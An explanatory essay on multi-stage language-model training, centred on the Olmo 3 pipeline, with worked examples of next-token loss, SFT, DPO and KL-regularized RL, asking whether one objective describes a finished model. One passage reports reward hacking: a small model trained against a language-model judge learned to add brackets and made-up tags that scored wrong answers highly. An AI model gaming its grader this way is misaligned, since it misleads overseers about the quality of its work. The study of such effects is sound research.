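# Multi-stage training and whether a single objective describes a deployed language model

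## The stages of training and what "a single objective" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and generates text by drawing from those probabilities. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights little by little to improve a numerical score of the model's output. The models behind chat assistants and coding agents are trained in several stages, each with its own data and score. The model first learns to imitate text, mostly from the web. In later stages, it learns to imitate example answers, favour the better of two answers, or produce solutions that pass an automatic check.

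People infer what a model is "trying to do" from the score that shaped it, so it matters whether one objective describes the finished model. The claim that a chatbot only predicts the next word is based on the first stage of training, while the worry that it will flatter its users, or cheat on any automatically marked test, is based on later stages. Such inferences affect how much people trust a model and which failures they look for. If the stages favour different behaviour, an inference from one score may describe only part of what the model does, or a tendency that later training removed.

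### Losses, rewards and distances

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete reply y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a reply of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1. A model viewed as a distribution over replies is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring what they do. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the model's choice of token as the only source of randomness.

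A loss is the number that a training step lowers. For next-token prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. A gradient step computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. An objective is the same quantity with the sign flipped so that higher is better.

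A reward is a score r(x,y), typically for a complete reply. It may come from a separate model fitted to people's preferences, a fixed rule such as a unit test, or a language model acting as a judge. A reward constrains the reply less than the next-token loss does. Two correct proofs in different words can earn the same reward, while the next-token loss favours the exact wording of the training example.

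The base model is the model before developers train it to be an assistant. Asked for the capital of France, it may simply continue with more questions about capitals. Lambert (2026) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to show what later training has to change. During that training, developers often keep a fixed copy of an earlier version of the model, called the reference model and written π0, and measure how far the new model has moved from it.

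The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. KL(p||q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. Suppose that only two replies are possible, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the newly trained model gives A 0.99 and B 0.01. Averaged over the new model's samples, the divergence is

KL(π||π0) = 0.99·ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64.

Averaged over the reference model's samples, it is

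KL(π0||π) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61.

The second number is larger because half of the reference model's samples are B, which the new model almost never produces. If the new model gave B no probability at all, KL(π0||π) would be infinite, while KL(π||π0) would rise only to 0.69. Whether a departure counts as serious therefore depends on which direction of the divergence is used.

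### The Olmo 3 pipeline

Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their full training process, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage. The table follows Olmo 3 Think 32B, a 32-billion-weight model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

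| Stage | Data | Loss | What varies from the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and code | Next-token loss | Training starts from random weights |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, in each of two parallel runs | Next-token loss | More mathematics, code and question answering; some example instructions and reasoning |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | Next-token loss | Sequences grow from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens |
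| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | About 2.25 million prompts with replies (45.2 billion tokens) | Next-token loss on the reply | Data consist of assistant replies, most of them from other models |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 200,000 pairs of replies | Preference loss relative to a reference model | The loss compares a better reply with a worse one |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Negative average reward, without a KL penalty | The model generates the replies itself |

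Four of the six stages use the same formula, the next-token loss, on different text, but they are not interchangeable. The long-context extension increased the length of text the model could handle, and during that stage the model's score on a group of mathematics benchmarks fell from 69.7 to 61.4. A loss consists of a formula and a data set, and changing either one changes what training rewards.

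DPO brings in a new formula. Each training example holds a prompt x, a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. With |y| for the length of a reply in tokens and σ for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the loss on one example is

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|)·log[π(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x)] − (β/|y⁻|)·log[π(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x)] ).

At the start of the stage, π equals π0, so both inner logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. The loss falls when the chosen reply gains probability, relative to the reference model, faster than the rejected one. The constant β sets how strongly a given change in these relative probabilities affects the loss. Neither reply has to be worth imitating. For Olmo 3, the chosen replies came from Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model, and the rejected ones came from a much smaller model in the same family.

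Ettinger and colleagues isolated the effect of the formula by training on the same chosen replies in two ways. They started from a 7-billion-weight version of the model after SFT, which had an average benchmark score of 70.3. Continuing next-token training on the chosen replies alone lowered the average to 64.5. Using DPO, with the same replies paired with rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. The two runs differed only in the rejected replies and the loss that used them.

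In the RL stage, the model writes eight replies to each prompt and a checker scores them. Mathematics answers score 1 if they match the known answer and 0 otherwise. Code has to pass test cases, replies to precise instructions have to meet every stated constraint, and another language model grades ordinary chat between 0 and 1. The training step compares each reply's score with the average for the eight. If three are correct, the average is 0.375, so a correct reply counts as +0.625 and an incorrect one as −0.375. The step then makes the correct replies more likely. The first release stopped after 750 steps of 128 prompts each, or roughly 768,000 replies. The team later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

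Other developers arrange their stages differently. Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, treats the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, as the starting point of the field. It consisted of instruction tuning on about 10,000 examples, then training a reward model, then RL against that model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, alternated between fine-tuning and RL, doing each twice. Several 2026 models, including DeepSeek-V4, end with a stage that Olmo 3 lacks, in which one model learns to match the outputs of several specialist models. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its record is complete, and it is simpler than many of its successors.

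### What remains of an earlier stage

After the long-context extension, the Olmo 3 pipeline stops computing the next-token loss on web pages, so SFT, DPO and RL do not penalize the model for predicting those pages less well. Usually, a new stage replaces the old loss instead of adding to it. An earlier stage can then affect the finished model through the weights the next stage starts from, or through a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

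How much of the starting model survives depends on how far later training moves its weights. Olmo 3's learning rate, which scales the size of a gradient step, peaked at 6×10⁻⁴ in pretraining and at 7×10⁻⁸ in DPO. Step sizes under different losses are not strictly comparable, but a rate almost four orders of magnitude lower, used for a single pass through 200,000 preference pairs, suggests that DPO changed the weights only slightly.

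The penalty term appears in the standard objective for RL on language models, which Lambert gives as the average reward minus β·KL(π||π0). In the example of the two replies, suppose reply A gets a reward of 1 and reply B gets 0. Moving from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.99 and 0.01 raises the average reward by 0.49 and produces a divergence of 0.64. With β = 1, the penalty exceeds the gain in reward, so training would stop short of this move. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.064, and the move improves the objective. The objective therefore depends on the reference model, including whatever the earlier stages trained into it, and developers set the strength of that dependence by choosing β.

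In Olmo 3, only the DPO stage has such a term. Its loss refers to π0, and so indirectly to the results of SFT. For the RL stage, Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty, as several other teams had done, because it restricts the updates and training remained stable without it. The earlier stages therefore affect RL only through the weights they produced. A clipping rule still limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, but it compares the model with its own recent version, so it does not stop small changes from adding up. In the 7-billion-weight run, the divergence from the reference model grew gradually throughout RL.

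The boundaries between the base stages are less sharp. Midtraining keeps some high-quality web text so that the model does not drift too far from its pretraining data, and two thirds of the long-context mix comes from the midtraining data. Midtraining also includes instructions and worked reasoning, which resemble the data used in the assistant stages, so even the "base" model has already been trained on some of the kinds of material that come later.

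People also shaped the model by judging its behaviour against standards that were not part of any training loss. The team tried several learning rates for SFT, compared the resulting checkpoints on benchmarks, tested the best ones with informal "vibe-test" questions, and averaged the weights of two of them. It stopped DPO early because scores rose at first and then fell with further training.

### Three senses of "single objective"

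The claim that a model has a single objective can mean at least three things.

1. Shared objective: there is one fixed function that every training stage improves.
2. Optimality: there is one function for which the finished model is approximately optimal.
3. Predictive description: there is one short description that predicts the model's behaviour in new situations.

A toy example shows that a description can predict a model's behavior even if its training stages share no objective. Suppose a model can greet a user only with "Hello" or "Bonjour". The first stage trains it to say "Hello" with probability 0.99, the second trains it to say "Bonjour" with probability 0.99, and the third restores the probabilities from the first. No function can have increased at every stage, because the third model would then have a higher value than the first, and the two are identical. The description "it greets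 people in English" still predicts what the final model will usually do, and the model is close to optimal for a function that assigns 1 to an English greeting.

Real pipelines do not return to an earlier model so exactly, but a model's score on a single measure can return to an earlier value. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which a language model judges the quality of chat answers. Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 69.1 on it after SFT, 78.6 after DPO, and 69.1 again after the extended RL run. Over the same three checkpoints, its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 70.7 to 78.1. So chat quality, as AlpacaEval measures it, was not the shared objective of these stages. Based on these figures, the shared objective could be performance in competition mathematics. It could also be the benchmark average, which rose in a separate comparison of 7-billion-weight models from 70.1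 after SFT to 72.7 with DPO and 74.1 with RL as well. But the developers used the average to choose among recipes and did not use it as a loss in any stage.

A shared objective is also easy to invent after the fact. For any pipeline that never returns to an earlier model, one can define a function that counts the stages completed, and every stage increases its value. Similarly, every model is optimal for a function that gives all replies the same score. Saying that the stages share an objective, or that the model is optimal for one, is informative only if someone can specify the function without first looking at the finished model.

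A model may not maximize its objective function even when that function is explicit. The team stopped training Olmo 3.1 Think at 2,300 RL steps because it ran out of computing time, while the model's performance was still improving. The model had not reached the maximum of its last training objective, let alone one covering all the stages.

Training stages can also share an objective that doesn't describe how the model behaves on new prompts. For example, every stage might reward a model for correct sums of numbers below 100, until it makes no mistakes on them. The model is then optimal for the shared objective on the prompts used in training. Asked to add two six-digit numbers, it may apply the same method, or it may make errors with no pattern that can be described in a sentence. Its training score is the same in both cases, because no stage tested longer sums.

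## Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning: imitation of a data distribution

The first four stages of the Olmo 3 pipeline, from pretraining to SFT, all train the model to lower its next-token loss. A model that minimized this loss would reproduce the distribution of its training text, including the mistakes.

### The loss and its optimum

Let p be the distribution of the training text. The next-token losses along a text y add up to −log π(y), because the probability of the text is the product of its token probabilities. The average loss per text is therefore

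L(π) = −Σ p(y)·log π(y),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y)·log p(y) splits this into two parts:

L(π) = Σ p(y)·log[p(y)/π(y)] − Σ p(y)·log p(y) = KL(p||π) + H(p).

The cross-entropy loss is the sum of the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π), and the entropy of the data, H(p), where p is the data distribution and π is the model. Entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and training cannot change it. The forward KL is the divergence averaged over samples from the data. It is zero if π equals p and positive otherwise, so the data distribution is the only optimum. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) derive this identity for pretraining and for each prompt in SFT.

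Suppose "tea" follows a prompt 70% of the time and "coffee" follows it the other 30%. The table compares the next-token loss, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), with two possible rewards.

| Model's probability of "tea" | Next-token loss | Average reward if "tea" scores 1 | Average reward if a match with the actual next word scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
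| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.7, where it equals the entropy of the data. At 0.9 the loss is higher by 0.154, which is the forward KL. Both rewards are highest when the model always answers "tea", because an average reward is linear in the model's probabilities and so has its maximum at an extreme. The loss, however, contains a logarithm, so it grows without limit as the probability of "coffee" approaches zero. If "tea" is the correct answer to a question and "coffee" is a common error, a model that imitates the data perfectly makes the error 30% of the time. Its probabilities accurately forecast the data, a property called calibration that later stages may disturb.

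The distribution p is an idealization. A training set is finite, and most long passages occur in it only once, so a model that fit the set exactly would always continue such a passage the way the training text does. Developers want the model to match the wider distribution the text came from, and they check this on text held out of training.

### What the loss does not determine

The forward KL is an average over the data, so it does not constrain the model on prompts that never occur there. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a small artificial language. Every string in the language, such as "aabb", follows two rules: it has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in the data, and how the model continues it does not affect the loss.

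The trained model nevertheless completed such prompts with matching counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with an additional loss, one on helpful examples and one on misleading ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the counting rule at very different rates. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, tendencies that come from the network's architecture and training procedure.

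Real prompts rarely have a probability of exactly zero, but very rare ones raise a similar problem. A prompt contributes to the divergence in proportion to its frequency. If it makes up one in a billion samples, and the model's continuations diverge from the data's by 10 nats, the total rises by only 0.00000001 nats. In a simplified statistical model of text, Reizinger and colleagues proved that a distribution able to learn a task from examples in its prompt can be approximated arbitrarily closely, in KL divergence, by distributions that lack this ability. A low next-token loss therefore doesn't establish that a model has a single objective in the third sense, a short description that predicts its behaviour in new situations.

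The loss also creates no preference about which tokens come later, because it scores predictions on text that already exists. Suppose a text continues with A half of the time and B half of the time. After A the next token is certain, and after B it is one of 100 equally likely tokens. A model that raised its probability of A to 0.9 would not make the later text more predictable, since B would still occur in half of the training examples. Its average loss on the first token would rise from 0.69 to 1.20 nats, and its loss on the second would stay the same. Steering towards text that it can predict well therefore does not lower a model's loss.

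A deployed model, however, generates text by continuing from tokens it sampled itself. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, an older method of training a system on an expert's recorded actions. In both, an early error can lead to a situation the expert never recorded, where further errors become more likely.

### Midtraining as a change of mixture

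*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines midtraining as an intermediate phase that mixes specialized text, such as code or mathematics, with general pretraining text. The ideal prediction is then a weighted average of the sources' distributions. If the "tea" prompt is equally common in old and new text, and the new text always continues it with "coffee", an equal mixture lowers the ideal probability of "tea" from 0.7 to 0.35. When the context reveals its source, as a line of Python usually does, almost all the weight falls on that source. A model can therefore, in principle, learn code without changing its predictions for ordinary prose.

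Liu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion weights on 128 billion tokens each, some on web text alone and others with specialized data mixed in partway through. They then fine-tuned every model on a narrow task. For the largest model, a mixture with 20% code reduced the loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, and the loss on web text was almost unchanged (3.070 against 3.075). A mixture with 12% mathematics reduced the loss on school mathematics problems from 0.942 to 0.851 and also improved the model's prediction of web text. Mixtures that did not match the task made little difference. In smaller models, switching entirely to specialized data gave worse results than mixing, both on the task and on web text.

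Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, count changes to the learning-rate schedule and context length, as well as to the data mixture, as part of mid-training. A difference between models before and after this stage therefore need not come from the mixture.

### The target of supervised fine-tuning

In SFT each example consists of a prompt and a reply, and only the reply counts towards the loss. *CODEBLOCK* (2026) writes this with a mask m, which is 1 for a reply token that counts and 0 for one that does not:

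L = −Σ m_t·log π(y_t|x, y_<t) / Σ m_t.

Here y_<t stands for the reply tokens before position t. Ordinary SFT sets m to 1 for the whole reply. The prompt is context for the model but adds nothing to the sum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the prompt is excluded because the model should learn to answer users, and training on their questions can lead it to memorize prompts.

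The target is now the distribution of replies in the new data set. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took many of the replies from other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. To build one set of Python examples, they generated up to 16 solutions per problem and kept those that passed automatically written tests. They also removed replies that mentioned other developers or repeated themselves excessively. A model that matched this target perfectly would imitate the other models' replies as filtered by the Olmo team.

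The SFT loss has no term for the pretraining data. If every SFT example answers the "tea" prompt with "coffee", the SFT loss approaches zero as the probability of "coffee" approaches 1. When that probability reaches 0.99, the loss on the pretraining data has risen from 0.611 to 3.227, so neither loss is an objective that both stages share.

Liu and colleagues show that, for small steps, the effect of SFT on the pretraining loss depends on how closely the gradients of the two losses align. SFT lowers the pretraining loss if the gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they conflict. A small learning rate limits the increase, but *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that models trained this way did not perform as well on the new task as with a larger one, even after more passes through the data.

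The loss in a later training stage includes a term for earlier data only if developers add one. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), half of the 600 million midtraining tokens repeat pretraining text, partly to reduce forgetting. All of the repeated text comes from a single formal-logic collection, so the added term directly protects predictions on only a narrow part of the original data.

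### Why SFT is not a fixed reward applied to the base model

The rewards used in the next stages give good replies more weight and bad ones less. SFT instead imitates the demonstrations, so it can suppress good replies that they leave out. Suppose the base model solves a problem correctly by method A with probability 0.5 and by method B with probability 0.3, and gives a wrong answer, C, with probability 0.2. A reward of 1 for correct answers multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor in the tilted distribution (the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward), so their ratio stays at 5 to 3. If all the demonstrations use method B, the SFT target gives B a probability of 1 and both A and C a probability of 0, even though A is correct.

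If the base model gives every demonstrated reply some probability, one can always construct a reward afterwards that turns the base model into the SFT target. This reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the target distribution to the base model's distribution. It restates the data, so it could not have been written down without them.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a general version of the contrast in a simplified setting. RL strengthens all the base model's strategies that work on the training problems, while SFT keeps only those with the most support in the demonstrations. In practice, the effect depends on how well the demonstrations suit the model. SFT on replies from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The Qwen model also outperformed the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

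*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as an RL gradient. The implied reward is zero unless the model's reply is identical to the demonstration, in which case it is 1/π(y|x). A demonstration with probability 0.01 has a weight of 100, which falls to 2 once its probability reaches 0.5. Jiang and colleagues infer from this that SFT is a special case of RL. The gradients do match, but the "reward" changes with every update. Its average is also 1 for every model, because the probability of producing the demonstration is multiplied by one over that probability. There is nothing to maximize, so developers could not have specified this reward in advance.

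Wu and colleagues cancelled the factor 1/π by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. Across five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% with the modified loss. The modified loss amounts to a plain reward for matching the demonstrated token, as in the last column of the table above, so its optimum is to always choose the most common continuation rather than to match the frequencies in the data.

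SFT does reweight the base model by a fixed criterion when the demonstrations are the base model's own replies and a checker has removed the failures. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists several such methods, including STaR and ReST. In the example above, removing C leaves A with 0.625 and B with 0.375, so their ratio does not change.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested how the choice of SFT target affects forgetting. A small network was trained to label pictures of digits, and any label that was correctly odd or even was accepted, so many different labellings were perfect. When SFT used an arbitrary correct labelling, the network forgot an earlier task, recognizing clothing, faster than it did with RL. When SFT used the correct labelling closest to the original network in KL divergence, the network forgot less than it did with RL. The difference in forgetting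 therefore came from the distribution that the network learned.

### The mixtures behind the "prior"

Discussions of later training often treat the base model as a prior, a starting distribution that rewards then modify. It is easy to picture this prior as a model of the web, but developers compose it deliberately. For the pretraining mixture of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many 30-million-weight models on different proportions of the sources, then chose proportions that they predicted would give the lowest average loss on benchmark answers. They also repeated the web pages they rated highest up to seven times. The midtraining mixture is further from ordinary web text:

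| Source | Share of Olmo 3 midtraining tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% |
| Code, about half of it rewritten by a model | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning, mostly written by other models | 8.3% |
| Instructions with replies | 6.1% |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0% |

The instructions include material from the SFT set of Tülu 3, an earlier assistant from the same institute. Some of the reasoning came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In a trial with an intermediate version of the mixture, including the instructions and reasoning raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, with the total number of tokens unchanged. Other developers add such data too. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites evidence that a model needs considerably less SFT later if instructions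 make up about 1% of its training samples.

The base model can learn even the formatting of this data. When the Olmo team left in the markers that separate chat turns, the model produced them in its answers. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.4 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. The team replaced the markers with blank lines.

Skipping SFT does not avoid this influence. The team also trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, and had included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining partly to prepare for that run.

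## KL-regularized reward training as Bayesian conditioning

Supervised fine-tuning fits a model to collected replies. Reward training with a KL penalty also has a target distribution, but no one has samples from it. This target, called the tilted distribution, is found by multiplying each reply's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaling. Bayes' rule has the same form, since it multiplies a prior by a likelihood and rescales to get a posterior. If every stage followed this rule exactly, the factors from successive stages would multiply, and one formula would describe the result. This is the best case for a single objective, but real pipelines often break the assumptions it depends on.

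### From comparisons to a reward

Raters can often compare two replies more easily than they can write a good one. In the usual procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the model after SFT writes two replies to a prompt and a rater chooses between them. Developers then assume that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

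P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(x,y1)) / [exp(r(x,y1)) + exp(r(x,y2))] = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)).

A reward difference of 0 predicts an even split between two replies, a difference of 1 predicts that raters choose the higher-reward reply 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with one added layer that outputs a number. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where y⁺ is the reply the rater chose and y⁻ is the other. This is the negative log of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, so the fit is maximum likelihood, as in next-token training.

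Comparisons determine only the differences in reward between replies to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. The size of a difference reflects how consistently raters choose, which need not match how much better one reply is. If 95% of raters choose against a reply because of a spelling mistake, but only 60% do so because of a subtle false claim, the fitted penalties are about 2.9 and 0.4.

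### The penalized objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, developers train the model to raise E[r] − β·KL(π||π0), the average reward minus the weighted divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, which the notation can then leave out, this is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π0(y)].

Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log[ π(y) / (π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) ].

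The denominator does not sum to 1 over all replies. Let Z be its sum. Dividing by Z gives the tilted distribution,

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and so the denominator equals Z·π*(y). The logarithm of Z is the same for every reply, so it comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π||π*).

The first term does not depend on π, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the tilted distribution, and the only optimum is π = π*. The derivation requires a positive β and a finite Z. It also shows that reward cannot introduce a reply that has zero probability under the reference model, because multiplying zero by the reward factor still gives zero.

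Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the reference model and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the factors exp(r) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, which sum to Z = 2.154. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The table compares this distribution with two alternatives.

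| Policy | Average reward | KL(π‖π0) | Objective J at β = 1 | KL(π‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Tilted distribution | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Always C | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.07 |

In every row the last two columns sum to 0.77, which is log Z. With β = 0.25, the tilted distribution becomes about 0.002, 0.052 and 0.946. A model that always answers C has lost all its diversity, yet it then scores 1.424, only 0.014 below the maximum of 1.438.

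Supervised training can also use the same target. Fan's *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that sampling replies from the reference model and weighting each one's next-token loss by exp(r/β) minimizes the forward KL to the tilted distribution. Out of 100 samples in the example, 60 would be A, 30 B and 10 C. With β = 1, their total weights would be 60, 82 and 74, which match the target's proportions. With β = 0.25, the ten C samples would carry about 95% of the weight, and a smaller batch might contain no C samples. In experiments on Qwen3 models, Fan found that methods with the same kind of learning signal made nearly identical updates when the reference model covered the good replies well, but diverged when it did not.

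### Modelling, inference and collapse

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model π0 as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. Computing this posterior directly would require evaluating Z, a sum over every possible reply, which is infeasible. Variational inference avoids the sum by searching a family of manageable distributions for the one with the lowest reverse KL to the posterior. Here the family is every distribution the network can represent, and RL training performs the search.

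Korbak and colleagues argue for the Bayesian reading by considering training without the KL penalty. Average reward alone is highest when the model always gives the best reply, as in the earlier "tea" example. Neither better exploration nor a reward that captures human preferences perfectly would change this. They call this outcome distribution collapse, and cite reports of less fluent and less varied text after reward maximization in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. In their view, the penalty changes the goal from finding a single best action to finding a distribution, which is what a language model already is.

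The paper also reports what it calls a double dissociation. Maximizing reward without the KL term degrades the model, while Generative Distributional Control, a non-RL method that minimizes the forward KL to a target distribution, gives results comparable to KL-regularized RL. The paper concludes that the combined method succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

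The first half of that argument now looks too general. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems with and without a penalty, whose strength they did not tune. When fixed rules scored the answers, a model with half a billion parameters reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. When another language model judged the answers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. Trained against such a judge without the penalty, the smaller model had learned to add brackets and invented tags that earned high scores for wrong answers. In these runs, the penalty helped where the reward was easy to exploit, a separate benefit from preserving the variety of the original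 model.

The separation of modelling from inference is a more durable part of the case. Modelling means choosing the target distribution, and inference means producing samples that follow it. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. For a rule such as "never use a curse word", one can multiply the prior by 0 for replies that break the rule and by 1 for all others. Inference need not involve training. In the three-reply example, one can subtract 2 from each reward so that the highest is 0, draw a reply from the reference model, and keep it with probability exp(r). A is kept 14% of the times it is drawn, B 37%, and C always. About 29% of all draws are kept, and they follow the posterior exactly, with no change to the model's weights. A bad result can therefore come from either a target that nobody should want or a failure to reach the target.

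Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, used this separation to steer agents whose weights they could not access. They ran several attempts at a task in parallel and trained a small model to predict how much reward each unfinished attempt would still earn. Periodically, they dropped attempts with poor prospects and duplicated promising ones. With exact predictions and enough parallel attempts, this procedure samples from the same posterior that KL-regularized RL approximates. It beat methods that only changed the prompt in simulated online shopping, science experiments and crafting tasks. With more computation at test time, it also beat smaller models trained with RL. But Hwang and colleagues kept only the best attempt from each batch, so the agent's final behaviour was not a random draw from the posterior.

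Their choice resembles an objection raised when researchers discussed Korbak and colleagues' argument online. One critic wrote that a decision-maker should usually converge on the output that looks best given its beliefs, since a random choice cannot improve on it. If users want ten different samples, developers can reward diversity directly, and closeness to web text is a poor substitute for it. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical device that keeps the model exploring and slows its change enough for the reward model to remain accurate. Others answered that feedback on hard questions may never be good enough to optimize fully, and that someone who wants a predictor rather than a decision-maker has reason to want a conditional version of the original distribution.

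Korbak and colleagues concede part of the objection in a footnote, saying that in translation or summarization people may care only about the single best output, although a full distribution still provides a measure of the model's uncertainty. In the example with β = 1, the posterior produces the worst reply, A, 28% of the time. That is hard to defend if the rewards are right, and more reasonable if they are rough guesses. Both sides accept the derivation but disagree about what the model is for and how far to trust its reward.

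The paper also lists limitations of the Bayesian account. The account does not explain why, in an earlier study of training on human feedback, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. It offers little help in choosing settings for a training run. It also takes the reward model as given, although reward models have exploitable errors and the annotators whose judgments they learn from disagree. In the studies that the paper cites, pairs of annotators agreed on 68% to 72% of comparisons.

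### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the tilted distribution can be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. In the example with β = 1, the log ratios for A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, and adding log Z = 0.77 to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the Bradley-Terry model never needs the last term. It uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels, and with it the sum over all replies. The predicted probability that a rater prefers y⁺ becomes

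σ( β·log[π*(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π*(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x)] ).

Substituting the model being trained for π* and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss. Developers can then fit the policy to comparisons in one step, without training a separate reward model or generating replies along the way. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that β·log(π/π0) can represent any reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term affects neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Like the reward constructed afterwards for SFT, a reward of this form exists for any trained model that gives nonzero probability to the same replies as its reference.

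DPO and KL-regularized RL share an optimum if the data determine the true preference probabilities, but many data sets contain only one label for each pair. The loss on such a pair alone is −log σ(d), where d is the difference between the two scaled log ratios, and it keeps falling as d grows. If 88% of many raters preferred C to A, the best fit would be d = 2, but with a single vote for C, the best fit is an infinite d, whatever the value of β. The model then stays near its reference because the network has limited flexibility or because developers stop training early, as the Olmo team did when benchmark scores began to fall.

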